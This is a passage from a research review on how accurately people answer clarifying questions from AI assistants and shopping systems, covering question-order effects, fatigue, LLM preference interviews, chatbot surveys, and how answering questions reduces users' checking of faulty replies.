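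A company with many users can rotate the order of the options and measure how much more often people pick an option when it is listed first. For one traveller who answers once, rotation only makes the error unpredictable. It becomes useful when the assistant books several trips for that traveller, because picking the aisle seat both when it is listed first and when it is listed second is much better evidence of a preference than twice picking whichever option was listed first.

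Kalton and Schuman advise researchers to ask about anything important in several ways, with different wording and in different contexts. An assistant can rarely do that, because every repetition adds to the user's burden. One balanced question is enough for a seat the traveller can change later. Before buying a non-refundable ticket, the assistant could reasonably ask a second question in a different form. For example, after the traveller has said yes to a return flight on Sunday, it could ask, "Which day do you need to be home?"

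## A shopping system that asks until it finds the product

Most of the experiments described so far fixed their questions in advance. An assistant can instead choose each question based on earlier answers, so one wrong answer may also make later questions worse. Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, tested a shopping system that chose its questions this way, and they could check every answer against a product description. Their study shows whether answers get worse as users answer more questions, and how wrong answers affect the system's results. The study is old by the standards of AI assistants, and the system built all its questions from one template.

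### How the system chose its questions

Participants picked an Amazon category they knew, and the system assigned them a product from it. They read the product's title and description and looked at a picture, all of which then disappeared. The system asked questions of the form "Is [term] relevant to the product you are looking for?", and people answered yes, no or not sure. After each answer they saw pictures of the system's sixteen best guesses. They could stop at any time.

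Software extracted the terms from the product texts. In a screenshot from the conference version of the study, the system asks a shopper whose target is a set of children's chopsticks, "Is 'rosewood' relevant to the product you are looking for?"

The rule for choosing a term comes from Zou and Kanoulas (2019), in *Learning to Ask*. The system gives each product a probability of being the target, then looks for the term that comes closest to splitting the total in half:

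imbalance = |P(target has the term) − P(target lacks the term)|

Suppose four pairs of chopsticks remain, with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. "Rosewood" appears in the descriptions of the first and fourth, so its imbalance is |0.5 − 0.5| = 0. "Gift" appears in the first three, so its imbalance is |0.9 − 0.1| = 0.8. The system asks about rosewood because either answer rules out half of the probability, while a question about gifts would probably get a yes, which rules out only 10%. The full rule also favours terms that worked well in training. If every question splits the products evenly and every answer is right, ten questions are enough to find one product among 1,024.

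### Error rates by question position

Zou and colleagues ran the study under two conditions. In the first, when people answered incorrectly, the system carried on as if they had answered correctly. In the second, it used the answers they gave.

| | System corrected errors | System used people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 53 | 48 |
| "Conversations" | 1,025 | 1,833 |
| Questions per product, average (median) | 11.4 (7) | 21 (14) |
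| Correct answers | 73.1% | 78.3% |
| "Not sure" | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| Wrong answers | 17.3% | 12.2% |
| Stopped because they found the product | 77% | 38% |
| Stopped because they were tired of answering | 14% | 34% |
| Stopped because the questions were irrelevant | 7% | 22% |
| Rated the system 4 or 5 out of 5 | 84% | 54% |

Wrong answers did not become more common as a dialogue went on. Zou and colleagues plotted the answers by position in the dialogue, and the shares of right, wrong and "not sure" answers fluctuated but stayed at similar levels throughout. The group that answered nearly twice as many questions per product also made fewer errors, but this is weaker evidence because the study doesn't report assigning people to the two groups at random.

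The flat line is probably based on less data than it seems, because a "conversation" more likely means one question and its answer than a whole dialogue. If it meant a whole dialogue, people in the second group would have answered about 800 questions each for $2.50. In two similar studies by the same researchers, dividing the number of "conversations" by the number of products also gives roughly the average number of questions per product.

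On that reading, the first condition produced 1,025 answers from about 90 dialogues. Comparing the earlier half of those answers with the later half would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in errors of about 7 percentage points. For the second condition, the figure is about 4 points. Both figures are optimistic because they ignore that answers from the same person tend to resemble each other. So the study is evidence against a steep decline in accuracy, but it could have missed a rise in errors of a few points. The line is least certain for late questions, since half of the dialogues in the first condition ended by the seventh question.

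Which question people were asked mattered much more than when they were asked it. People answered a small set of questions wrong almost every time, and Zou and colleagues think this may be because the questions were ambiguous. If one answer in ten went to a question that everybody gets wrong, the error rate on all the other questions would be about 8%, compared with 17.3% overall.

Some of these errors may come from the scoring. People were supposed to answer yes if the term appeared in the product's title and description, but the system asked whether the term was "relevant". For example, the description of the children's chopsticks suggests using them to pick up cotton balls. If the system had asked about "cotton", a sensible shopper might have said no, which would have counted as an error.

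Wrong answers were also about as fast as right ones, averaging 7.1 seconds against 6.6. If people had been clicking carelessly, their wrong answers should have been faster. The share of wrong answers did fall among the slowest responses, perhaps because many of those were "not sure", which averaged 10.8 seconds. An assistant could not have used speed to pick out the mistakes. Asking people how hard they found the questions wouldn't have helped either, since 98% of the first group said they were easy.

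### How wrong answers lengthen a dialogue

Mistakes seem to have made dialogues longer, though there was no clear evidence of the reverse. The system ranks products largely by how many answers they match, so a wrong answer pushes the target down the list. Suppose ten questions each split 1,024 products in half, so that every product has its own pattern of answers. After one mistake, a single product matches all ten answers and the target ties with nine others for second place, so it still appears among the sixteen pictures. After two mistakes, eleven products rank above the target and it ties with 44 others for the remaining five places, so the shopper would see it only about one time in nine.

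At an error rate of 12.2%, about 35% of ten-question dialogues would contain two or more mistakes if the mistakes were independent. Shoppers who don't see their product then have to answer more questions or give up.

The extra questions may also be worse. The simplest version of the algorithm assumes that all answers are right, so it excludes any product that disagrees with an answer when choosing the next question. After a wrong answer, the system therefore picks terms that distinguish between products the shopper doesn't want. This would explain why the share of people who stopped because of irrelevant questions rose from 7% to 22% when the system used their answers. In the web-search experiment described earlier, people also put less effort into a question that followed a bad one.

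The share who stopped because they were tired rose from 14% to 34%. So wrong answers led to more questions, and more questions probably led to more fatigue. The error rate stayed flat, so there is no sign that fatigue in turn caused more wrong answers. A developer who looked only at an assistant's logs could get the direction of causation wrong. Long dialogues would contain more mistakes and more annoyed users, so the developer might try to shorten them, even though the original problem was a confusing second question.

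### Willing workers and remembered facts

Zou and colleagues were unlikely to find careless answers late in a dialogue because of how they selected participants. They recruited only workers whom Mechanical Turk had identified as high performers, and they excluded anyone who spent less than three seconds reading about the product or whose answers were right only about half the time. The accuracy rule removed people who clicked at random from early on, who are among those suspected of answering carelessly. It might not have removed someone who answered carefully at first and carelessly later.

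Paid crowd workers' performance can also stay steady over many tasks. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) examined workers who checked questions and answers about images in batches of 50. Those who completed at least 100 batches agreed with the majority 88.1% of the time at the start and 89.0% at the end. In a separate experiment with 1,134 workers, the researchers varied the accuracy they required, and people who fell below the threshold tended to leave instead of improving. A flat error rate may therefore reflect who does this work, and who stays, as much as how people respond to questions.

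The stop button probably had a similar effect. A tired shopper could leave at once, so the people who reached the twentieth question were still willing to answer it. In a survey, someone who wants to avoid follow-ups has to give a false answer. An assistant might get the same benefit from a button labeled "plan it with what you have", but an assistant that won't start until the user has answered everything would not.

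The task was to recall facts from a description. Participants' memory of it should fade, making later answers worse, so the lack of decline is slightly more reassuring than it first seems, unless practice at these unusual questions made up for the forgetting. But nobody had to work out what they wanted, so the study provides little evidence about harder questions, such as how much extra a traveller would pay for a pool.

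In one picture-guessing game, mistakes did cluster near the end. Oshima, Shinagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Pointing out Human Answer Mistakes in a Goal-Oriented Visual Dialogue*, examined 365 failed games in which one person asked yes-no questions about an object in a picture and another answered. Of 431 wrong answers, 231 came in the last turn. This is poor evidence that answering wore people out. The researchers looked only at failed games, and they point out that players can correct an earlier mistake and still win, while a mistake in the last turn is final. They also expected later questions to be harder, because these tend to involve more complex objects and relations.

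### Two similar studies with different error rates

The same research group ran two smaller studies with the same basic task. *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems* (Zou, Chen and Kanoulas, 2020) had 21 workers answer an average of 15 questions per product. They were right 95% of the time, unsure 3.5% and wrong 1.5%. *Learning to Ask* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2022) had 26 workers answer an average of nine questions. They were right 77% of the time, unsure 11% and wrong 12%. The study with longer dialogues had a much lower error rate, so length can't explain the difference.

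Workers in the first of these studies might have done so much better than those in the main one because they saw the extracted terms along with the product before the questions began. But workers in the 2022 study also saw the extracted information beforehand and still got 12% wrong. The first study also discarded terms that the extraction software rated as unreliable, which may have removed some of the confusing questions.

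The form of the questions more likely explains that. The 2022 system asked people to supply a value, as in "What price would you like?", whereas the 2020 systems only asked them to recognise a term. Some of the "correct" values were also strange, such as an "outstanding" price and "real" quality, because software had extracted them from customer reviews. Only 71.4% of workers found these questions easy, compared with 95.2% in the study with 1.5% errors. This explanation is a guess, because there were so few workers and the studies differed in so many ways, but it fits the main study's finding that errors depended heavily on the question.

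When people rarely made mistakes, the system in the recommender study ranked the target among its top five products in 33% of dialogues after five questions, 85% after ten and 91% after twenty. The last ten questions added little, even though almost all the answers were correct.

### Assistants that use language models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how the accuracy of people's answers to a language-model assistant changes from one question to the next. The nearest recent figure comes from *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025), in which 42 people played a version of Battleship in pairs. One player could ask up to 15 yes-no questions per game, and the other, who could see the whole board, answered them. People answered 92.5% of 931 questions correctly, with little difference between simple questions and ones that depended on earlier events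 in the game. But the questions came from a person rather than a language model, and the researchers had left out questions whose correct answer was in dispute, which are probably the ones people get wrong most often.

Other recent work measures something else. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied how people treat an assistant's reply after answering its questions. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) tests a shopping agent on a simulated shopper told to cooperate and answer exactly what the agent asks, so the shopper's answers can't show human fatigue. Real shoppers may seldom reach an eleventh question. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), 40 people shopped with Amazon's assistant Rufus and took only about two turns per task.

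*Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) provides better recent evidence on how a single error can lengthen a conversation. It describes an assistant that is told "not before 6 p.m." and records that the flight must leave before six. The assistant then proposes one wrong flight after another, because it has ruled out the right one. The paper's method, Loci, starts when the user rejects a proposal. It estimates the probability that each of the assistant's conclusions ruled out what the user wants. The assistant then drops the most doubtful conclusions, asks the user to confirm the moderately doubtful ones and keeps the rest. Compared with the best alternative tested, Loci reduced the extra turns needed after a failure by 46 to 79%.

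Those errors were the assistant's misreadings, which a confirming question can correct. The shoppers' errors are harder to correct this way, because so many came from questions that misled almost everyone. Someone who said no to "Is 'cotton' relevant?" would probably say no again. An assistant that suspects such an answer is wrong would do better to reword the question, or to ignore the answer and show the products that the answer had ruled out.

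## Language models that interview people about their preferences

The shoppers in the product-finding studies answered questions about an item they had just read about. A language model can also interview people about their own preferences, and researchers can then check whether it predicts their choices. Such experiments mostly test the last step, in which the assistant infers the user's preferences from their answers. Other experiments compare chatbots with web forms, or add automatic follow-up questions, to see whether a conversation changes how much effort people make.

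### From an interview to a prediction

The usual design goes back to *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4, a model now several generations old. GPT-4 interviewed each person for five minutes, writing each question after reading the conversation so far. The person then judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 used the transcript to estimate how likely they were to say yes to each. The interviews covered which online articles people would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and what a valid email address looks like.

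Some people answered open questions about topics such as their hobbies and why they enjoyed them. Others answered yes-no questions, such as "Do you enjoy reading articles about health and wellness?", or judged invented examples, such as an article on yoga and mental health. A comparison group had up to five minutes to write down their preferences. When the subject was articles, two more groups judged real headlines instead. The study had 388 participants, with about 20 to 30 for each combination of method and subject.

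The score was the probability that the model gave to the person's actual answer. A prediction of an 80% chance of yes scored 0.8 if the person said yes and 0.2 if they said no. Li and colleagues calculated the improvement over the model's guess before the interview, minute by minute, and used the area under that curve to reward methods that learned quickly. For example, if the improvement rises steadily to 0.10 over a five-minute interview, it averages 0.05, but if it reaches 0.10 within the first minute and stays there, it averages 0.09.

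The interviews generally improved the predictions, but for email addresses, only the invented examples improved them significantly. By the researchers' count, interviews beat written descriptions in seven of ten comparisons on the time-weighted score and in six of ten on the final score. Yes-no questions beat written descriptions on all three subjects, but the sample for the loaf of bread was too small to rule out chance.

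The yes-no questions worked despite the evidence that people say yes too easily, perhaps because they asked about interests rather than proposing actions, and because people could type whatever they liked. One person answered "Sometimes" to one question and told the model in reply to another that they tried to avoid politics but did sometimes read political articles. Yes-no questions are also quick to answer, so the model could probably fit more of them into five minutes.

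The written descriptions of email addresses made the predictions slightly worse than they were with no information, though this could be noise. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one that ended in .edu. So people can misdescribe their preferences before anyone questions them, and an interview that shows them an odd case may correct the mistake.

People rated how mentally demanding the interview or writing had been on a scale from 1 to 7. They generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing a description in an empty text box, and they found yes-no questions and examples less demanding.

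### Whether the interview changed people's minds

An interview could appear to work because it changes people's preferences to match the model's picture of them. To check this, Li and colleagues compared the share of people who said yes to each test case after an interview with the share after writing a description. The shares were similar, so the researchers concluded that the interviews had not shifted people's judgments.

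The check is evidence against large shifts in one direction, but it can't rule out smaller ones. For the loaf of bread, it compared 91 people who had been through an interview with 30 who had written a description, so a difference of up to about 20 percentage points on any one case could be chance. Shifts in opposite directions would also cancel out. Everyone had just spent several minutes thinking about their preferences, so the comparison can't show whether that thinking changed those preferences.

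People could also look back at their answers while they judged the test cases. The researchers told them to follow their intuition if it conflicted with those answers, but couldn't verify that they did. A traveller who has just told an assistant "I'm not a museum person" might reject a museum in Lisbon to stay consistent, then happily visit it on the trip. The assistant's prediction that they would reject it would be scored as correct, even though the preference didn't outlast the conversation.

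### Choosing the most informative comparison

GPT-4 had no explicit measure of what remained uncertain about a user's preferences. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) used a statistical model to choose the questions instead. GPT-4 first listed ten features of news articles that readers might care about, such as whether an article discusses science. The statistical model gave each feature an uncertain weight and picked the comparison likely to reveal most about those weights. GPT-4 then put the comparison into words, with two invented articles as illustrations.

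Each option in a comparison had two of the ten features, which allows 45 options and 990 different pairs. The statistical model assumes that

P(person chooses A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

where an option's score is the sum of the weights of its features. Suppose a traveller's weights are 2 for the sea, 1 for quiet, 0.5 for museums and −1 for nightlife. A lively beach town scores 1 and a quiet museum town scores 1.5, so the traveller would choose the beach town about 38% of the time.

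The value of a comparison is its expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty about the weights. If answers contained no errors, a comparison would yield one bit when the system considered both answers equally likely, and 0.47 bits when it could already guess the answer with 90% confidence.

Careless responding reduces this gain quickly. If a fifth of the answers are random clicks, one answer in ten is wrong, and even the ideal question yields only 0.53 bits. An assistant would need nearly twice as many questions to learn the same amount, which could tire the user further. The model in this study allows for inconsistent answers but assumes that the fifteenth answer is as reliable as the first. If people get careless, its estimates will be too confident.

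About 40 people tried each version, again for five minutes, and then chose between real *New York Times* articles in 15 pairs. The statistical model's questions led to better predictions than comparisons that GPT-4 chose alone, and the model also predicted choices better than GPT-4 did from the same answers. Predictions were significantly worse when people had to interpret the raw lists of features themselves, so the wording mattered as well as the choice of question. People reported similar mental demand with every method.

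Handa and colleagues also asked people to rank the ten features by importance, but these rankings predicted their choices poorly, possibly in part because a ranking doesn't show how much of one feature a person would give up for another. For example, a traveller can truthfully rank price above location and still pay €20 more to avoid a long bus ride.

### Interviews that feel complete

Handa and colleagues asked people how well the questions had covered their preferences, right after the interview and again after the test. People who had answered comparisons that GPT-4 wrote on its own gave high ratings at first, but their ratings fell significantly after they saw the test articles. The predictions for this group were no more accurate than those for the others.

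Written descriptions showed a similar pattern in the earlier study. People's average rating of how well they had covered their preferences fell from 5.3 to 3.9 out of 7 for articles, and from 5.4 to 4.8 for the loaf of bread.

Users can judge whether an assistant's questions were sensible, but they can't easily notice that it left out an important one. A traveller who has answered twelve questions about beaches and food may feel well understood, and realize that the assistant never asked whether they can climb stairs only when it proposes a hotel at the top of 200 steps. A satisfaction rating is therefore more informative after the user has seen some real options. Even then, the rating may partly reflect how unusual those options are, so a better test is whether the assistant can predict choices it hasn't seen.

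This should also temper some encouraging results from recent AI interviews. Geiecke and Jaravel (2025), in *Conversations at Scale*, built a platform on which a language model interviews thousands of people. According to a summary by LSE (2025), participants rated the interviews 3.58 out of 4 for capturing their thoughts and wrote 142% more words than people who typed into open text fields. The extra words are a sign of effort, but participants gave their ratings without any test cases to compare their answers with.

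*From Weights to Words* (2026) describes an experiment that lets people correct the system's conclusions during the interview. Participants make 20 choices between two options. After each choice, the system states what it infers, for example "You value Tradition Adherence", and preselects how strongly the participant holds that value. The participant can change the level or remove the statement. This can catch a wrong inference early, but a tired person may accept the preselected level without reading it.

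At the end, participants see predictions for two new pairs and rate their accuracy. Agreeing with a highlighted prediction is easier than choosing independently, so the ratings may overstate the system's accuracy. Participants rate a simpler model in the same way, so this bias should affect the comparison between the two models less than the ratings themselves.

### Training a model to begin with general questions

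Developers can also train a model to ask better questions instead of relying on instructions. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) began with complete descriptions of people's taste in films, which a language model had written from their past ratings. They removed the details one at a time, the most specific first, and generated a question that would recover each missing detail. They then trained a small model to produce the corresponding question for each incomplete description.

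The trained model asked about genres and decades first, and about special effects and humour later. Its first five questions gathered broad information, and its sixth and seventh turned to details. With up to ten questions, it raised the overlap in wording between the recovered and the complete descriptions from 0.40 to 0.68 on one standard measure and from 0.28 to 0.49 on another.

All of these results come from a simulated user that looked up each answer in the complete description. The study therefore shows that the model learned to ask for missing information, but not that a person would supply it. It also did not test whether a fuller description led to better film recommendations.

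Starting with general questions may still suit people who get tired, provided those questions are the most useful, because the least important details then come last. But specific questions are sometimes more useful. For a traveller who uses a wheelchair, a question about steps matters more than a general one about beaches.

### Whether a chat makes people try harder

A chatbot might hold people's attention better than a form because it feels like talking to someone. In *Comparing Data from Chatbot and Web Surveys*, Kim, Lee and Gweon (2019) gave 117 Korean adolescents an 86-item questionnaire about internet use, either as a web form or through a scripted chatbot. Both versions came in formal and casual wording. The researchers measured how much each person's ratings varied within a group of items, with 0 meaning identical answers.

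| Version | Variation in answers | Ease of use (1–5) | Enjoyment (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual chatbot | 0.62 | 3.98 | 4.17 |
| Formal chatbot | 0.52 | 3.65 | 3.50 |
| Casual web form | 0.50 | 3.69 | 3.74 |
| Formal web form | 0.53 | 3.64 | 3.52 |

Only the casual chatbot got more varied answers. The web forms arranged items in grids, which make it easy to click down one column, but that can't be the whole explanation because the formal chatbot had no grids and its users' answers were no more varied. The casual chatbot also turned statements into questions, so its friendly tone may not fully explain the difference.

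More varied answers aren't necessarily more accurate, since someone who clicks at random will also give varied answers. But people in the chatbot groups took about 27 minutes, compared with 17.5 for the web form, which makes hasty clicking a less likely explanation. Dropout was similar, at 10.2% for the chatbot and 8.6% for the form, so the chatbot took longer without making the task seem harder to people.

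Results for written answers conflict. *Tell Me About Yourself* (Xiao, 2019) compared a chatbot that asked follow-up questions with an ordinary web survey among about 600 people, and found more engagement with the chatbot. *Taking the Chat out of Chatbot?* (Sachdeva, Kim and Dennis, 2024) found that people wrote shorter and worse reviews through a chatbot than through a form. Both groups were about equally satisfied, so satisfaction again didn't reflect the difference. A chat window alone evidently doesn't make people try harder, and it may encourage brief messages unless the chatbot asks for more.

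### Follow-up questions and easy agreement

*AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2025) reports a web survey of 1,800 American adults that tested two kinds of follow-up question from a chatbot. The survey covered national problems, the economy, news sources and work. The chatbot asked one group for more detail, with questions such as "Could you be more specific?", and asked another to confirm its interpretation of their answers. It could ask at most one follow-up per survey question. A third group got no follow-ups.

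Requests for detail made answers about national problems and the economy more specific and led people to explain their views more often. But the added text contributed little that other respondents hadn't said, as measured by how unusual its wording was. This may not matter for an assistant, which needs to know what a particular traveller wants, even if every other traveller wants the same.

The follow-up questions that drew out this detail also lengthened the average interview from three minutes to six. People rated ease, frustration and satisfaction slightly worse, by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but these ratings exclude anyone who had already quit. In one of the groups with follow-ups, 88 people (about 13%) dropped out, compared with 43 (7%) in the group without. The paper attributes the 88 to the confirmation questions, but its question-by-question analysis finds extra dropout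 only after requests for detail, with an increase of 2 to 3 percentage points at the first question.

When the chatbot asked people to confirm its interpretation of their answers, they almost always accepted it, but human coders who read a sample of the same answers often rejected it.

| Subject | Respondents who said the interpretation was right | Interpretations that most coders accepted |
|---|---|---|
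| Most important national problem | 95.9% | 79.7% |
| Economy good or bad | 96.2% | 90.9% |
| Reasons for that view | 96.2% | 66.7% |
| Main news source | 93.0% | 60.9% |
| Occupation | 91.8% | 77.9% |

Respondents know what they meant better than coders do, so some of the gap may reflect poor coding. But respondents chose "none of the above" less than 5% of the time, while coders chose it for 10 to 40% of answers. Barari and colleagues think acquiescence is the likely cause. An assistant that asks "So you'd like somewhere lively, is that right?" could get the same kind of yes from a traveller who only meant that they didn't want to be far from a restaurant.

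They propose showing the interpretation as the suggested choice in a list of categories. This would at least make the alternatives visible, although, based on the experiments with car buyers, some people would probably accept the suggestion without reading the list.

### Thirty-one questions from a machine

The AI interviewer in *Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026) was far more persistent. The trial randomly assigned students to a chat with a small language model or with a trained but non-expert human interviewer. The 41 analysed interviews were about asking for help with academic work. Both kinds typically lasted just under half an hour, but the model took three seconds to write a question, while the humans took 39.

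| Average per interview | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 31 | 14 |
| Characters per answer | 112 | 150 |
| Characters in total | 3,244 | 1,968 |
| Specificity (1–5) | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Relevance (1–5) | 4.9 | 4.9 |

Students wrote 65% more in total for the AI interviewer. Their individual answers were shorter, but the sample was so small that this difference could be chance. Specificity didn't differ significantly either, though the trial couldn't rule out an advantage of up to about 0.7 points for the human interviewers.

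Five of the 20 students with the AI interviewer skipped questions. They did so 22 times, or for about 3% of the questions they got. None of the 21 students with a human interviewer skipped any, although both groups had the same skip button. Guven and colleagues suggest that the model's later follow-ups may have felt repetitive, but also that people may find it less awkward to ignore a machine. If the second explanation is right, it would help assistants, because a skipped question does less harm than an invented answer.

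### Where more questions stop helping

Li and colleagues describe elicitation as a trade-off. In simplified form, a good method minimises

a × effort + b × disagreement between the model's predictions and the person's choices

where a and b express how much each matters. Both they and Handa and colleagues held the interview at five minutes and compared how well each method did in that time. This is a fair way to compare styles of question, but it doesn't show whether a two-minute or a fifteen-minute interview would be better.

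The minute-by-minute scores help only a little, because if predictions stop improving after the fourth minute, the model may have run out of useful questions or the person may have stopped thinking about the answers. The trial with the students can't separate the effect of the number of questions from the effect of the interviewer. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) compared a long interview, of up to 123 questions and 30 minutes, with a short one by the same AI system. A higher proportion of people who got the short version felt at least as comfortable with the AI interviewer, but only 24 people answered the follow-up survey, and comfort is weak evidence of accuracy.

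To find the point at which more questions start to degrade the elicited preferences, researchers could randomly assign interviews to end after 3, 6, 12 or 24 questions, then have everyone choose between the same new hotels. They would also need to ask some identical questions at different points in the interview, as the questionnaire experiments did, to tell whether answers get worse because people tire or because the later questions are worse.

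Such an experiment would have to be larger than those run so far. With 40 people per group and 15 choices each, as in Handa and colleagues' study, a comparison of final accuracy would reliably detect only differences of about 7 percentage points or more, even if everyone were equally predictable. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about 80 people per group.

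## Accepting an assistant's reply after answering its questions

A traveller can answer every question accurately and still get a bad plan, because the assistant may make a mistake when it writes the reply. The traveller is then the last person who can catch it. Zheng and colleagues tested whether answering questions makes people check the reply less and, as a result, take worse actions. Their system always followed the answers people gave, so the experiment leaves out differences in how well an assistant uses those answers.

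### A lock that arrives too late

Each of the 180 participants worked through three of six everyday decisions, such as buying earbuds, renting a flat or planning a night in New York. They read a brief with three requirements and sent it to an assistant as a ready-made request. Half of them got a reply straight away. The other half first answered two questions, each with two options, and then got a reply that followed their choices.

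In one task, people had to choose a smart lock. The lock needed a keypad and had to be installed within a week, and a neighbour needed access on eleven days to feed a cat. The assistant might ask whether the person wanted to install the lock themselves or have someone else do it. A person who preferred to install it themselves could then get a reply that recommended doing so, at no cost, but mentioned that the mounting bracket would take two weeks to arrive, which was too late for the deadline.

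Two of each person's three replies broke one requirement in this way, and the third met them all. For people who had answered questions, one fault lay in a topic the assistant had asked about and the other in the topic it hadn't. The researchers rotated the faults so that the assistant had asked about each fault's topic half the time. Replies were about 200 words long and the brief stayed on the screen, so people could find every fault by comparing the two. But the faults were not obvious. In a pilot with 21 people, six spotted a broken requirement, and only one spotted a factual error that could be found by checking the sources.

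### Quicker reading and readier acceptance

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time reviewing the reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Time deciding what to change | 81 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Replies accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% |
| Correct replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faults named in a request for changes | 38% | 30% |
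| Faults people later said they had noticed | 50% | 40% |

The differences in time and acceptance are statistically significant, but the sample was small. The 14-point rise in overall acceptance could plausibly be from about 4 to 24 points. The differences in naming and noticing faults could be chance. The noticing figures are also less reliable because people reported what they had noticed after the researchers had explained each fault, when it is easy to believe you saw it all along.

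People who answered questions also spent less time on correct replies than those who weren't asked any (53 seconds against 76), so the gap did not arise only because people without questions stopped to study the faults they found. But these times exclude time spent on the questions, so some people may have done part of their thinking while answering rather than thinking less.

Overall, questioning didn't make people worse at telling good replies from bad ones. They accepted correct replies 22 percentage points more often than faulty ones without questions, and 24 points more often with them. After being questioned, they were more likely to accept both kinds of reply, which is partly reasonable because the replies now suited them better. The share of faulty replies that prompted a request based on personal taste fell from 18% to about 11%, so some of the extra acceptance came from people who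 would otherwise have objected to a matter of taste rather than to the fault.

People who had answered questions accepted 60% of faulty replies when the fault lay in a topic they had been asked about, and 43% when it lay elsewhere. People who got no questions accepted 39%, so most of the extra acceptance was for faults in the topics asked about. Those who had answered questions also named faults in these topics less often than other faults (23% against 37%). Whether they noticed them less often is unclear, since the difference between 37% and 43% could be chance. Someone the assistant had asked about fitting the lock was therefore more likely to accept the reply despite the late bracket than someone it had asked only about the type of lock and the neighbour's visits.

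Even when people said they had noticed the specific problem, they left the faulty paragraph unchanged 24% of the time. Perhaps they didn't bother to correct it because the lock and its deadline were imaginary. People might check more carefully when the stakes are real. On the other hand, the instructions told participants to compare the reply with the requirements, and travellers at home get no such instruction.

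### Satisfied users who didn't find the questions tiring

The questions had benefits. On seven-point scales, people who had answered them gave higher ratings than the other group for how well the assistant understood what mattered to them (5.4 compared with 4.9) and for their satisfaction (5.3 compared with 4.9). They also asked for changes based on personal preference less often, after 11% of replies compared with 19% in the other group.

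A rough calculation suggests that a better fit to people's preferences can explain all of this last drop, without supposing that they kept quiet about things they disliked. When the assistant asked nothing, the system picked one of two options at random for each of three topics, so there was an 87.5% chance that at least one was not the option the person would have chosen. After two questions, the system picked at random only for the third topic, and the probability fell to 50%. That is a relative fall of 43%, close to the 42% fall in preference requests.

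Fatigue is unlikely to explain the reduced checking. People answered only two questions and rated their usefulness at 7.7 and 8.0 out of 10. Only 17% agreed that answering them took extra effort, and both groups found judging the reply about equally demanding. So people can put less effort into the rest of a task without feeling burdened, and an assistant that monitored annoyance would have found users happier even as they checked less.

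People may like being asked questions even when their answers don't improve the results. *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (2024), a survey of research on search, describes a study of voice search in which clarification improved users' experience even where it didn't improve the system's performance. This is another reason not to judge questions by users' satisfaction.

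### Why people might check less

Zheng and colleagues favour two explanations, which may both be true. The first is that the exchange makes a matter feel settled. In conversation, people ask and answer questions until they are confident they understand each other, then move on. Someone who has discussed getting the lock fitted may feel the subject is closed, even though they discussed who would do the work but not the deadline. This fits what people reported afterwards. Those who had answered questions felt less need to double-check (5.1 against 5.7 out of 7) and felt they had fewer requirements to keep track of, but their general trust in the assistant was not significantly higher.

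The other explanation is that the reply looks personal. When a paragraph begins with the reader's own choice, the assistant seems to have paid attention, so the reader skims the rest of it. In the experiment, paragraphs on topics the assistant had asked about always followed the person's choice, while the remaining paragraph followed a random option. Both explanations therefore predict that people will accept more faults in the paragraphs on those topics, and the data can't distinguish between them.

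A third possibility is that people who had already weighed two options were familiar with them and could read about them faster. That would explain the shorter reading time, but it doesn't obviously explain why they felt less need to check or accepted more faults. It might indirectly, if people who know a topic look only for the option they picked.

An experiment could separate the effects of personal fit, familiarity and the exchange itself by adding them one at a time. A week earlier, all participants would state their preferences in a questionnaire without knowing its purpose. The first group would get replies with random options, and the second would get replies that matched their questionnaires, so a difference between them would come from personal fit. The third group would also get matching replies, but would first read the pairs of options without choosing, which adds familiarity.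 The fourth group would also answer the assistant's questions. If acceptance of faulty replies rose only in the fourth group, the exchange itself would be responsible.

If users check a reply less because it fits their tastes, an assistant that remembers those tastes and asks nothing will reduce checking just as much. If they check less because they took part in an exchange, even a pointless question will have the same effect.

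### Corrections are also answers

Users continue to reveal preferences after an assistant stops asking questions. A traveller who replies "not that hotel, it's on a main road" has revealed a preference that the assistant's questions may not have covered. Developers increasingly use such reactions to improve their systems. *Promptile* (2026) describes a tool that suggests pieces of text for a user's prompts, records whether the user accepts, rejects, replaces or revises each suggestion, and adjusts later suggestions accordingly.

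Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, set out what a model can learn when people edit its drafts. The edited text is an example of what to write, and it is also evidence that the user prefers the new version to the old one. The amount of editing serves as a penalty:

cost = distance between the assistant's reply and the user's edited version

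If the user changes nothing, the reply counts as needing no edits, just like a perfect one. Misra and colleagues tested their methods on simulated users, so they couldn't measure how often real people leave a mistake alone because they didn't check the reply.

In the experiment on questions, accepting a reply was only weak evidence that it was correct. Without questions, people accepted correct replies about 1.6 times as often as faulty ones, and with questions about 1.5 times as often. If an assistant was 80% sure that its reply met the requirements, an acceptance should make it about 85% sure in either case. A request for changes was, if anything, slightly more informative after questions, because it was twice as likely for a faulty reply as for a correct one, compared with 1.6 times as likely without questions. But questioning reduced the number of such requests. Of every 100 faulty replies,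 people sent back 61 if they had answered no questions and 48 if they had answered two.

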